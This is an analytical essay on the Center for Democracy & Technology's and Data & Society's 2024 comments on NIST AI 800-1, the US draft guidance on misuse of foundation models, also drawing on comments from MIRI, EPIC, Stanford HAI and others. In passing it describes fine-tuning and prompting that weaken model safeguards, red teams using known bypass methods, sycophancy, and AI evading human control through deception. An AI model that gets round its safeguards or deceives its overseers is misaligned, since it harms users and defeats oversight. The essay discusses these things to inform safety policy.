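# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's comments on NIST AI 800-1, the US draft guidance on misuse of foundation models

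## The July 2024 draft guidance and the organisation that answered it

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) is draft US government guidance for companies that build powerful AI models. It covers how developers can keep people from deliberately misusing a model, for example to build a weapon or to make sexual images of a real person without their consent. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and invited public comments on each. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital civil liberties organisation in Washington, commented on both drafts, jointly with the research institute Data & Society in September 2024 and on its own in March 2025.

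### Who wrote the draft, and on what authority

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, does measurement research and writes technical standards and guidance. The government set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to support the Commerce Department's new work on AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). President Biden had assigned that work in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, which directed the department to write guidelines for AI developers on testing their models, and on assessing and managing the safety and security of the most capable ones. NIST AI 800-1 was part of the response. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, between CDT's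 first and second sets of comments.

No developer had to follow the guidance. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the press release of 26 July 2024, calls the contents "voluntary best practices". Five days later Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and described the institute as "not a regulatory organization". In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading the document and then asking Google or Microsoft to show that they followed it, and Kelly agreed that this was the idea. If voluntary guidance works this way, its exact wording matters a good deal, because customers and journalists are likely to ask only for what it lists.

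The institute's remit was broader than its early work. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), lists risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. But in slides from June, *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Kelly (2024) gave the testing programme an initial focus on capabilities that could threaten national security. At the July event, Kelly added that regulators already had authority over uses such as lending and hiring decisions, while the institute worked on the underlying frontier (most advanced) models.

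### Dual-use foundation models and misuse risk

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that people can then apply to many different tasks; the models behind general-purpose chatbots are the familiar case. The definition of a *dual-use* foundation model comes from section 3(k) of the order, which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) prints in full. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

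- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks through automated discovery of software flaws
- helping an AI system evade human control through deception

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them or filtering its inputs and outputs. They do not affect whether a model meets the definition of dual-use. For example, a model that could explain how to culture a pathogen is dual-use even if the public version always refuses to.

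The draft's glossary defines misuse risk as the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, which excludes accidents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gave CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, and deception and obfuscation as examples, and added two harms that the order's definition does not mention: child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of real people. These additions fit the definition awkwardly, because some image generators are far smaller than it requires. The institute acknowledged in an endnote that people can misuse such models too, but left them out of the guidance.

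### How the first draft works

The institute built the draft on NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework, which the U.S. Department of Commerce describes as a voluntary tool for managing risks to individuals, organisations and society. The draft sets out *objectives*, which are outcomes to aim for; *practices*, which are suggested ways to achieve each objective; *recommendations* on how to carry out each practice well; and *documentation*, which is the information a developer could give the public or selected outsiders to show what it did. The first objective, for example, is to anticipate misuse. One practice is to keep a list of threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, for what task, how, and with what harm. One recommendation is to consider asking outside experts what the list has missed. The documentation includes the list and an account of how the developer chose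 its entries. A developer may substitute its own practice if it documents the substitute equally well and explains why it works at least as well.

There are seven objectives, with 21 practices between them.

1. *Anticipate potential misuse risk.* Before building a model, the developer writes threat profiles, estimates the damage if each attack succeeded, and forecasts the model's dangerous capabilities from those of similar existing models. The estimate should compare the model with other tools the attacker could already use. The usual name for that difference is marginal risk.
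2. *Establish plans for managing misuse risk.* The developer decides how much misuse risk is too much, and plans the security measures and safeguards it will need to stay below that level.
3. *Manage the risks of model theft.* Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it beyond the developer's control. A developer that relies on secrecy to keep a model safe should therefore build it only once it can protect it well enough.
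4. *Measure the risk of misuse.* The developer tests for dangerous capabilities, often using safer stand-in tasks, and brings in red teams, people who try to make the model cause or assist harm in order to find its weaknesses. The red teams should be external experts, independent of the developer.
5. *Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models.* The developer matches safeguards to the level of risk, gathers evidence that they work, and only then gives more people access or gives them deeper access.
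6. *Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.* This covers monitoring and plans for incidents, along with protection for employees who report problems. The developer should also promise not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith, and pay bounties for the flaws they find.
7. *Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk.* The developer publishes regular reports, shares details of its risk management with people independent enough to hold it to account, and reports misuse to AI incident databases.

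Before listing its objectives, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave seven reasons why managing misuse risk is hard. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge may be weak evidence of real danger, since an attacker may also need a laboratory, materials and a means of delivery. Experts on biological weapons are scarce, and much of what they know is closely guarded. Evaluators cannot safely or ethically imitate some attackers. The institute also called methods for evaluating safeguards "nascent", though its fifth objective depends on evidence that safeguards work. CDT and Data & Society later addressed the mismatch between these difficulties and the confident tone of the objectives.

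### The passages that drew comments

In the scope section, the U.S. AI Safety Institute stated that the document does not address "bias, discrimination, and hallucination" (the tendency of models to produce plausible but false statements). It called these risks important and referred developers to other guidance, including NIST's Generative AI Profile. NIST released the final version of the profile on the same day as the draft, with just over 200 suggested actions for addressing 12 risks, including misinformation, hate speech and hallucination. A developer that read both documents would find all of these subjects covered, but with bias treated separately from deliberate misuse. CDT and Data & Society objected to that separation. Each side could cite the executive order. Its definition of a dual-use model concerns security, the economy, health and safety, while equity and civil rights are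 among the eight principles that Biden told agencies to follow in carrying out the order.

In the same section, the institute addressed the practices mainly to a model's initial developer, reasoning that this company has the most influence over what the model can do, who gets access to it and which safeguards it has. Cloud companies that run a model on the developer's behalf share some of the responsibility. The institute said that deployers, the companies and people who build products on a model someone else developed, have an important role but "are not the focus of this document". It did include one recommendation, a single sentence under Objective 7, that developers share the steps deployers should take against misuse, but CDT and Data & Society wanted much more.

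Under Practice 2.1, the developer should set risk thresholds, the levels of misuse risk it will not exceed. These reflect its general willingness to accept risk, which the draft calls risk tolerance. The developer should set a threshold for each threat profile, considering how much the model would cut the cost of an attack or how many more people could carry one out, and should "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks". It should revise the thresholds as circumstances change, for instance when the expected benefits grow. The institute proposed no thresholds of its own and no method for weighing benefits against risks.

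For all of that, the draft recommends documenting only the thresholds themselves. Elsewhere the institute also wanted reasons. Under Practice 1.1 a developer should explain how it selected its threat profiles, and under Practice 5.3 it should give its basis for concluding that a particular release was safe enough. A company could therefore publish a threshold and show in detail that its model stayed below it without explaining why the threshold was not lower. CDT and Data & Society asked for that explanation.

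Objective 5 applies the thresholds to decisions about access. A developer should increase access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed", which means at least that they fall within the developer's own tolerance. This covers both API and open-weight releases. With an API, a programming interface, outsiders send requests to a model on servers that the developer or its partner controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them privately and modify them. The institute noted that sharing weights can severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. It also warned that customers who can fine-tune a model through an API, training it further on new data, may be able to weaken its safeguards.

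Appendix B, a table of example safeguards, returns to the same problem. It recommends that developers consider when it is appropriate to make weights widely available, because after release they can do little to take the model back or prevent others from changing it. An endnote adds that developers should weigh any limit on access against the benefits of openness, such as innovation and research, including safety research. According to the table's last entry, if the other practical safeguards are not enough, it "may be appropriate" to change the plan substantially "or else not develop the model at all". Despite this tentative wording, a developer of open-weight models reading Objective 5 and Appendix B together could conclude that a risk it cannot control after release is a reason not to release, whatever good the model might do. CDT and Data & Society pressed the institute to rule out that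 reading.

### CDT, Data & Society and the call for comments

CDT is a nonpartisan nonprofit founded in 1994, according to *Center for Democracy and Technology*, the MacArthur Foundation's page on its grants to the organisation. CDT's work on the draft came through its AI Governance Lab. In December 2023, *Getting to know the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab*, a broadcast by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, introduced the Lab as "recently launched". Its founding director, Miranda Bogen, and its senior advisor, Kevin Bankston, had both worked at Meta. Bogen told the IAPP that the Lab aimed to move the debate over AI rules from high-level concepts to practical detail. The comments on NIST AI 800-1 fit that aim, since much of their content is proposed changes to particular practices.

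Data & Society is an independent nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, automation and AI. CDT and Data & Society both published arguments in May 2024 for a sociotechnical approach to AI policy, which means assessing a technology together with the people, institutions and social conditions around it. They apply that approach to the draft in their joint filing, making six main requests over 16 pages. The filing lists Bogen and Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, as contacts.

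Neither group was a stranger to the institute. When the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024, as a body of more than 200 members to support the institute's work, the founding list from NIST (2024) included CDT and Data & Society alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They were therefore commenting on guidance from a body they were already advising, together with the companies it was meant for. (The consortium has since dropped "safety" from its name. CDT is on the NIST membership list of October 2026; Data & Society is not.)

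The comment period ran until 9 September 2024. In its Federal Register notice, *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), NIST asked the public five optional questions about practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, differences between kinds of release and kinds of model, real-world monitoring, documentation that protects trade secrets, and cooperation along the supply chain. The last two were close to what CDT and Data & Society wanted to discuss. None of the questions covered the exclusion of bias or how to set thresholds, but NIST also invited suggestions on every part of the draft, including additions and deletions. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's January 2025 announcement of the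 second draft.

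## September 2024: which harms count as misuse, and who should assess them

In the first of their six requests, CDT and Data & Society asked the institute to widen the draft's scope to include bias, discrimination and hallucination. They argued that people can deliberately use a model to discriminate or spread falsehoods, which is misuse in the ordinary sense. They also argued that developers cannot properly manage the harms already listed in the draft, such as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), without considering bias.

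### Deliberate discrimination and falsehoods

The draft's glossary requires only that someone deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, so it clearly covers the deliberate uses that CDT and Data & Society described. They gave the example of a malicious user who exploits a model's existing biases, or retrains it, to reinforce stereotypes or discriminate when allocating resources. They also cited an experiment in which researchers got past the safeguards of open-weight models, which then responded to requests such as one for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. As a precedent for the deliberate use of falsehoods, they cited Russia's use of social media to exploit social divisions before the 2016 US election.

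But the draft has a further condition, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the seven objectives for models that people might misuse "to deliberately harm public safety", and used "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security, and public health or safety. A foreign campaign to disrupt an election could meet that condition, and so could a flood of false medical advice during an epidemic. A landlord who uses a chatbot to screen out applicants of one religion does deliberate harm, but it is a stretch to call that a threat to public safety. The video game is a doubtful case too. The experiment showed that safeguards could fail, but it did not show serious harm, and a developer following Practice 1.2 would also ask how much the model added to what a bigoted game designer could already do.

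The institute applied this condition loosely to its own list. CSAM and NCII injure particular people, often one at a time, and the institute included both as current harms from misuse without explaining how they threaten public safety. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to NIST AI 800-1 Draft* (2024) describes the guidelines as covering deliberate harm to "individuals, public safety and national security", which is broader than the draft's wording. If harm to individuals is enough to include NCII, it seems it should also be enough to include an organised campaign of racist harassment. CDT and Data & Society could have pressed this inconsistency harder.

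It is also unclear how much the institute meant to exclude. "Bias" and "hallucination" usually refer to unintended faults in a model, and the institute also excluded accidental harms to public safety in an endnote to the same paragraph. It may therefore have meant to exclude only unintended faults, and not deliberate discrimination. If so, one more sentence would have made this clear. CDT and Data & Society read the exclusion more broadly and expected developers to do the same. They feared that companies and policymakers would conclude that malicious discrimination and misinformation mattered less.

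CDT added, without giving figures, that these harms are likely to be at least as prevalent as other kinds of misuse. That may well be true, but a developer also has to estimate severity, and a single successful biological attack could do more damage than a very large number of abusive posts.

### Intimate images and the link with bias

CDT and Data & Society's other argument, which does not depend on what counts as misuse, was that bias affects who gets hurt and may affect whom the safeguards protect. Their main example was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They accepted that cyber attacks and sexual abuse imagery harm people in different ways, and that developers need different experts, tests and safeguards for each.

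CDT wrote that non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people, and that an estimated 96% of deepfake videos online are non-consensual intimate depictions. The 96% figure comes from a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, and predates the text-to-image generators that have since made such pictures much easier to produce. It measures only a share of deepfake videos, not how common NCII is or who appears in it. For the claim about victims, CDT cited other sources, including a White House task force report on online abuse and a study of websites that host non-consensual pornography.

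They made a similar point about phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. Different scams affect people of different ages, which they suggested arguably reflects unequal access to information about technology. In both cases, a developer that knows whom abusers target can test the requests an abuser would actually make and ask the people targeted whether its protections help. The two groups gave no comparable example for CBRN weapons, where the connection with bias is much less obvious.

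Their next claim was that safeguards can themselves harm the people they are supposed to protect. Automated data filters, they wrote, often disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people, and tools for detecting AI-generated NCII might similarly work badly for them. The evidence they cited was an audit by Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*

The audit examined a standard way of filtering image data from the web. CLIP, an OpenAI model, scores how closely each image matches its caption, and dataset builders discard the pairs with low scores. Hong and colleagues applied this filter to 12.8 million image–caption pairs and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. They searched the captions for words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender", and found that the filter excluded pairs with these words at much higher rates than pairs with other identity words.

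From a sample of 100,000 images, the researchers also took about 11,000 in which a commercial face-recognition tool found exactly one face, and used the tool's labels for gender. The filter widened an existing gap, from 42.1% more images labelled male than female to 63.9% more. It did not always disadvantage marginalised groups, however. When the researchers sorted the same faces by race, using a method based on CLIP's own associations, images labelled Black passed the filter most often and images labelled Asian least often.

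This is decent evidence that an apparently neutral filter can treat groups differently, but weaker evidence for the sentence that CDT and Data & Society based on it. The LGBTQ+ result concerns words in captions, and the researchers could not know who was in the pictures. CLIP filtering only checks whether a caption fits its image, not whether the image is intimate. A separate filter for sexual content had already run on the data, and Hong and colleagues did not test that filter for demographic bias, although they thought it might have some. They also cautioned that their results do not establish cause, because captions are more carefully written on some websites than others.

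The concern applies to some of the institute's safeguards more than others. In Appendix B, the institute suggested removing *known* CSAM and NCII images from training data. Developers can do this by comparing digital fingerprints of images against existing lists, as Hong and colleagues describe for CSAM, which leaves less room for a model's bias about what looks sexual. New images are not on those lists, so detecting them requires a classifier, a program that judges content it has not seen before. The worry about LGBTQ+ people is reasonable there. CDT and Data & Society made their claim conditional, saying the new tools will entrench existing inequalities if they fail in the same way.

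A developer could check for that failure by measuring a detector's errors separately for different groups. The institute could have recommended this check in a single line under Objective 5, without addressing every kind of bias a model might have. The NCII example is therefore a good reason to consider bias when managing misuse, but a much weaker reason to rewrite the scope section.

### The case for a narrow document

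An obvious reply to both arguments is that one document cannot do everything. For the excluded risks, the institute referred developers to NIST's own guidance and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document. CDT (2025) later conceded that no one document could practically deal with all the risks.

A more technical reason comes from the Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit supported by the AI industry. It endorsed judging CBRN threats by marginal risk, but said in a footnote that this may be the wrong measure for harmful bias, where it matters more whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. A discriminatory hiring tool does not become acceptable just because the previous one also discriminated. Guidance built around comparison with existing tools would therefore fit ordinary bias badly. This reasoning applies less to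 deliberate discrimination, where one can sensibly ask how much the model helps the person doing it.

Separate documents can leave some problems unaddressed. A team responsible for misuse might follow NIST AI 800-1 while another team handles bias under the Generative AI Profile, and neither might check whether the NCII detector works for gay men. I take this to be the strongest version of CDT and Data & Society's complaint, though they put it more generally, warning against the assumption that developers can manage each risk independently of the others.

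EPIC (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also wanted bias and discrimination in scope, and went further than CDT and Data & Society by asking the institute to treat misuse of foundation models as an extension of older AI risks. That would remove much of the reason for a separate set of objectives. EPIC mainly argued that bias risks "are misuse risks" because attackers exploit them. An attacker might use a model's biases to reconstruct its parameters or training data, or might plant a bias in a financial model to destabilise markets. These are real security problems, but much of what EPIC describes is tampering or data theft, which need not involve discrimination against any social group. The examples support adding such attacks to the guidance more than adding civil rights harms.

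EPIC made a stronger case on privacy, which it wanted the institute to address under all seven objectives. Developers train foundation models on huge amounts of personal data, and attackers can sometimes work out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in the training set, or infer sensitive details about someone in it. Developers can add random noise to hide individual records, but according to EPIC, adding it to the training data works better against one of these attacks and adding it elsewhere in the training process works better against the other. EPIC said that adding noise to the finished parameters may protect against both but makes the model much less accurate. It therefore asked for threat profiles to cover data breaches, impact assessments to cover privacy, and red teams to test for leaks. The institute had recommended protecting users' privacy when monitoring for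 misuse, but had said little about the privacy of people in the training data.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, took the opposite view on scope. MIRI (2024) accepted a document limited to misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It accepted this separation even though it thought the categories interact, because a malicious user who runs a powerful model carelessly makes an accident more likely.

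### Whom developers should consult

CDT and Data & Society's second request would matter even if the scope stayed the same. Whether someone misuses a model depends on what the model can do, but also on who can get access, what they want, how much computing power and knowledge they already have, and how well society can withstand the attack. The institute had said much the same in its introduction, but in the practices it suggested consulting external experts "with relevant expertise" and left developers to decide what was relevant.

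CDT and Data & Society wanted the institute to name social scientists, public health experts, advocacy groups and likely targets of misuse, and to recommend consulting them from planning through to monitoring after release. They said social psychologists and behavioural economists, who study why deception works, could help a developer test whether a model is good at it and suggest ways to make users more resistant. Epidemiologists could help with chemical and biological risks because they know how disease spreads and how exposure affects a community. Public health experts might also help a developer weigh preventing misuse against freedom of information and public education, for example when deciding whether a model should answer a nurse's questions about pathogens.

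The Frontier Model Forum noticed the same gap but favored scientific expertise. It asked whether "relevant expertise" meant this specifically, and stressed the value of microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience, who can judge whether an attack is feasible.

A developer following the draft would need both technical and social expertise. A virologist can say whether a model's instructions would work. But under Practice 1.2, developers should also estimate the damage from a successful attack and consider what might prevent the harm outside the model. Laboratory experience does not qualify anyone to predict how a health system would cope. Social expertise matters even more for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because the technical side is fairly simple and most of what a developer needs to know is how abusers and victims behave.

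CDT and Data & Society said less about the drawbacks of consulting more people. The institute had warned that information about CBRN threats may be closely guarded, so each additional person a developer consults might learn something dangerous. The two organizations also did not explain how a developer should choose among advocacy groups or what it should do when those groups disagree. A company could consult only the groups friendliest to it and still truthfully report that it had consulted affected communities.

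### Red teaming

These choices about expertise affect red teaming most directly, because a red team can only try the attacks it thinks of. CDT and Data & Society warned that a badly run exercise can be uninformative or even amount to "security theater", and they made three requests.

CDT first asked for subject-matter experts on the teams, such as gender violence prevention advocates for NCII and children's mental health experts for CSAM. Many attackers know their field well, so a team of generalists may underestimate them. Technical specialists can also miss risks. Experts in sophisticated cyber attacks might overlook simple phishing, and experts in dangerous virus research might not consider how a model could spread disinformation about an outbreak. CDT therefore also asked for people who study the social side of each harm, representatives of victims, and more diverse teams overall.

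The new element here is the social expertise, since the institute already wanted red teams of independent external experts chosen for their ability to achieve the team's goal. That expertise would probably help more with some tasks than others. An advocate who works with victims of NCII knows how abusers operate and can suggest realistic scenarios, but may have no skill at defeating a filter. The institute had also noted that imitating an attacker realistically can be unethical, for example when it involves generating NCII, so there are limits on what any team can try.

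CDT and Data & Society also asked developers to tell red teams about known ways around safeguards. Attackers can often find these methods publicly, so a team that does not know them will make a model look safer than it is. A developer could add specialists in these methods to the team, train the other members, or hand out written instructions, though the two groups warned that teams with minimal preparation tend to do worse. The draft already said that a red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, but it gave no advice on how to achieve this.

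Finally, they wanted teams to test models in realistic settings. If the public version will have a filter, the team should test the model with that filter. If the model will be able to search the web, run code, or work through long tasks without supervision, the team should test it with the same tools and software. The institute had asked for a "realistic deployment context" without defining it. Taking the advice too literally is risky, because a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. The Frontier Model Forum recommended evaluating both the complete system and the underlying model, and the institute had likewise told developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have.

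### Interpreting ambiguous results

Even a well-run test may not show how dangerous a model is. Evaluators often cannot test a dangerous ability directly, so they use a proxy, a safer task that resembles it. A model might answer questions about laboratory procedure well and still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon, or it might answer them badly and be more dangerous than its score suggests. The draft told developers to document their proxies and to allow for a model being more capable than the proxy shows. CDT and Data & Society also wanted developers to explain to their own staff and to deployers that the results could differ sharply from real-world risk.

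CDT and Data & Society also recommended qualitative evidence, such as expert judgement and scenario analysis, arguing that numbers can give a false sense of precision. But judgements are easier to skew than scores, and they recognised that people inside a company have strong incentives to read an unclear result as reassuring, and may do so without realising it. They therefore wanted developers to bring in outside experts when results are ambiguous, and to consult the communities most affected, who are often best placed to say how serious a harm is. Consulting affected communities seems right for NCII but less helpful for a pandemic, which affects everyone.

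MIRI shared the worry about false confidence but went further, saying that measurements of capability and risk might be too uncertain to guide decisions at all, perhaps for the foreseeable future. A model that fails to exploit one kind of software flaw may still be able to exploit another, especially if an attacker supplies the right documentation. MIRI asked the institute to say outright which of its practices are not yet feasible, and wanted developers to record their predictions about capabilities and how accurate those predictions turned out to be.

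MIRI was also much more willing to use numbers, at least for setting limits. Its example of a risk threshold was that a developer should not deploy a model if doing so has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to over 1,000 deaths. It conceded that nobody has a good way to tell whether a model crosses such a threshold. For the most severe risks it therefore wanted a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, checked by independent assessors. It also wanted outside experts and the public to scrutinise the thresholds, and developers to publish their documentation unless the details would be dangerous.

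CDT and Data & Society responded to uncertainty mainly by asking for more kinds of evidence and more people to interpret it. MIRI instead argued that if a developer cannot tell how capable a powerful model is, it may need to release the model only in a way it can reverse, which would favor an API over open weights.

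## September 2024: open-weight models, fragile safeguards and the weighing of risk

CDT and Data & Society wanted the institute to leave room for open-weight models, while MIRI preferred releases that a developer can reverse. In two related requests, CDT and Data & Society also asked that developers tell deployers how far to trust a model's tests and safeguards, and publish how they weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

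### Tests on a base model and risks in a product

Developers usually test a model before they know what products deployers will build on it. To test for an abstract concept like deception, they have to pick something measurable, such as how often the model bluffs successfully in poker. CDT and Data & Society argued that a measure chosen at this stage may mean little for a particular product.

Their main example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to give answers that fit what the user already believes or prefers. People often like such answers, so a developer might reasonably use sycophancy to measure how well the model could manipulate them. A high score would matter if someone used the model to influence votes or purchases, but very little in an app that sets reminders. As with proxy tasks, the two groups wanted developers to warn deployers of this in their documentation.

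In this example the test overstates the risk. Understating it is more worrying, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) gave better evidence that this can happen. It cited a study in which changing only the format of prompts shifted a language model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Stanford HAI therefore wanted developers to treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and to repeat their risk assessments after release. A deployer who adds better prompts or tools may have a more capable system than the one the developer tested.

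### Safeguards that weaken when people adapt a model

Many deployers fine-tune a model on their own data, through an API or by downloading the weights. CDT and Data & Society warned that this can easily undo the model's safeguards, even when the data look harmless and the deployer doesn't intend to remove the safeguards. Some common prompting methods can also weaken safeguards without changing the model's parameters. A shop that adapts a model to answer questions about its products could therefore unknowingly make it more likely to help a criminal.

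The safeguards on closed models are fragile too. In March 2024, CDT had sent comments on open models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. CDT (2024) described research that used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of an open model from Meta and a closed one from OpenAI. It also pointed out that closed tools had been used in some of that winter's scandals, including fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and robocalls in a synthetic version of President Biden's voice.

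As CDT acknowledged, open models differ in how their developers can respond to misuse. In those cases, Microsoft changed the filters on its image generator, and the voice company ElevenLabs blocked the user behind the robocalls. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither. It can offer a corrected version, but malicious users have every reason to keep the old one. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which followed in July, adds that the developer of a closed model can check the data customers send for fine-tuning and mix in safety training, but that these methods do not work reliably on open weights. Safeguards on both open and closed models are fragile, but this understates the difference between them.

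Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive modification. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model would never learn it. They tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats, and found that the safeguard held up better against later changes. Those models are much smaller than those covered by the executive order's definition, though, and a model can look up information missing from its training data. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), durable safeguards for models that can search the web do not yet exist.

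Attempts to make a finished model forget what it has learned have gone less well. The November *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that these methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that nobody has yet shown the newer ideas working at the scale of the most advanced models. In 2024, CDT and Data & Society described the whole field as in its early stages, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still describes it that way.

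### What developers could tell deployers

CDT and Data & Society asked the institute to advise developers on warning deployers that any modification might undermine a model's resistance to misuse. They also wanted developers to provide testing and mitigation tools or point deployers to existing ones. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer may never learn what product a deployer builds, while the deployer knows the product's users and can add a suitable filter.

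They praised Meta and Google for already doing this. Meta had published guides to responsible use with its open models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had begun releasing tools and test data for security and content safety. Google had released a toolkit with its Gemma models that included advice, software for interpreting a model's behaviour, and classifiers for filtering content. The two groups wanted the table in Appendix B to list this kind of help.

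This would take the institute one line in a table and would probably do some good. It would help only deployers who want to prevent misuse, since anyone who downloads a model to misuse it will ignore the toolkit. But there are many honest deployers, and criminals need no technical skill to exploit a badly protected product.

The warnings are harder to get right, because a developer must be able to measure how fragile a safeguard is before it can report this. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have proposed dozens of defences against modification but have tested them with different attacks and measures, so the results are hard to compare. The paper offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models. In 2024 a developer could honestly have warned that fine-tuning might weaken its model's safeguards, but it would have struggled to say by how much.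 Because that warning applies to nearly every model, it would not have helped a deployer choose between them.

### Risks that a developer cannot remove

The institute had listed immature methods for evaluating safeguards among its key challenges. CDT and Data & Society replied that methods for building safeguards are also immature, so some risks will remain that a developer cannot manage in the model itself, although a deployer might be able to manage them in a product. They objected that developers could read the draft as telling them to remove every such risk or withhold the model, even if its benefits clearly outweighed the risk. This reading would most disadvantage open-weight models, because several of the usual safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, depend on controlling access.

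The wording of Objective 5 gives this reading some support. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute also told developers to weigh benefits, and gave advice for cases where a model's weights are already widely available, such as planning how reports of misuse will affect later releases. This advice suggests that the institute did not mean to rule out open release. Still, the draft is ambiguous, and the worry is that a cautious company would respond by not releasing its models' weights.

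CDT and Data & Society blamed part of the problem on the order of the objectives. Under Objectives 1 and 2, a developer defines its risks and thresholds apparently before it starts building, when it does not yet know what the model can do, which safeguards will work or how useful the model will be. The two groups asked the institute to make clear that developers need not follow the objectives in sequence and should use later findings to revisit earlier decisions. The institute had already called risk management "an iterative process", so they were largely asking it to emphasize the point.

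### The evidence on open models

The two groups cited CDT's March comments and NTIA's July report to support the claim that open-weight models could bring substantial benefits. CDT had argued in its comments that open models spread power more widely, speed up innovation and allow more outside scrutiny. Deployers had told CDT in interviews that frequent changes to closed models and their terms of service made it hard to keep products stable. A company can run an open model on its own computers and keep its data private. Researchers can also examine an open model's internals, whereas a team studying racial bias could not run all of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 because access was limited.

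CDT asked for evidence of marginal risk and found little. It cited two studies from January 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, in which people role-played planning a biological attack. In both, the teams with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. CDT also argued that attackers mainly lack materials and laboratories, not information, so policies aimed at suppliers and laboratories might work better than limits on models.

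This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in March 2024, but it is a poor guide to current models. Leading developers of closed models have recently warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and the best open-weight models are only several months behind, according to *TamperBench*. Developers can still use CDT's method of asking what a new open model adds, though the answer may now be less reassuring.

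NTIA received 332 comments and reached a more guarded conclusion than CDT. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later.

The report sets three conditions for counting a risk or benefit as marginal:

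1. Open weights make it larger than it would be with a closed model.
2. It is larger than for other technologies, such as search engines, or for AI models outside the dual-use definition.
3. The new model adds to what people can already do with the open models in circulation.

The third condition, if applied carelessly, would let each developer excuse its release by pointing to the previous one. NTIA anticipated this and wrote that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. Anyone who demands proof of marginal risk before a release has to deal with that problem, which CDT's March comments do not address.

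### Stanford, ICLE and Mozilla

Other commenters on NIST AI 800-1 also defended open models, but made different requests. Stanford HAI supported the draft overall. It noted that some practices, such as monitoring an API, suit only some kinds of release, and asked the institute to affirm that such practices should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". Stanford HAI (2024) had defined marginal risk in its March response to NTIA by comparison with closed models and older technologies such as search engines.

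Stanford's rule creates a presumption in favour of open release but does not settle what should happen once there is evidence of marginal risk. Under CDT's approach, the developer weighs that risk against the benefits and may still release the model. Stanford did more to ensure that the evidence would exist, asking for evaluations that outsiders could reproduce and legal protection for researchers who run their own. It cited a May 2024 index in which only three of 14 major developers had reproducible evaluations for intentional harm. When so few companies let others check their tests, a lack of evidence of risk does little to show that a model is safe.

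The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) was much more hostile to the draft. It warned that measures to prevent theft and limit access to weights could "effectively shut down many open-source AI projects". This overlooks Objective 3, where the institute asked for protection against theft only when it is needed to manage misuse risk, so a developer that can safely publish its weights does not need to guard them. ICLE also wrote as if the institute were proposing a legal liability scheme, but voluntary guidelines do not create one.

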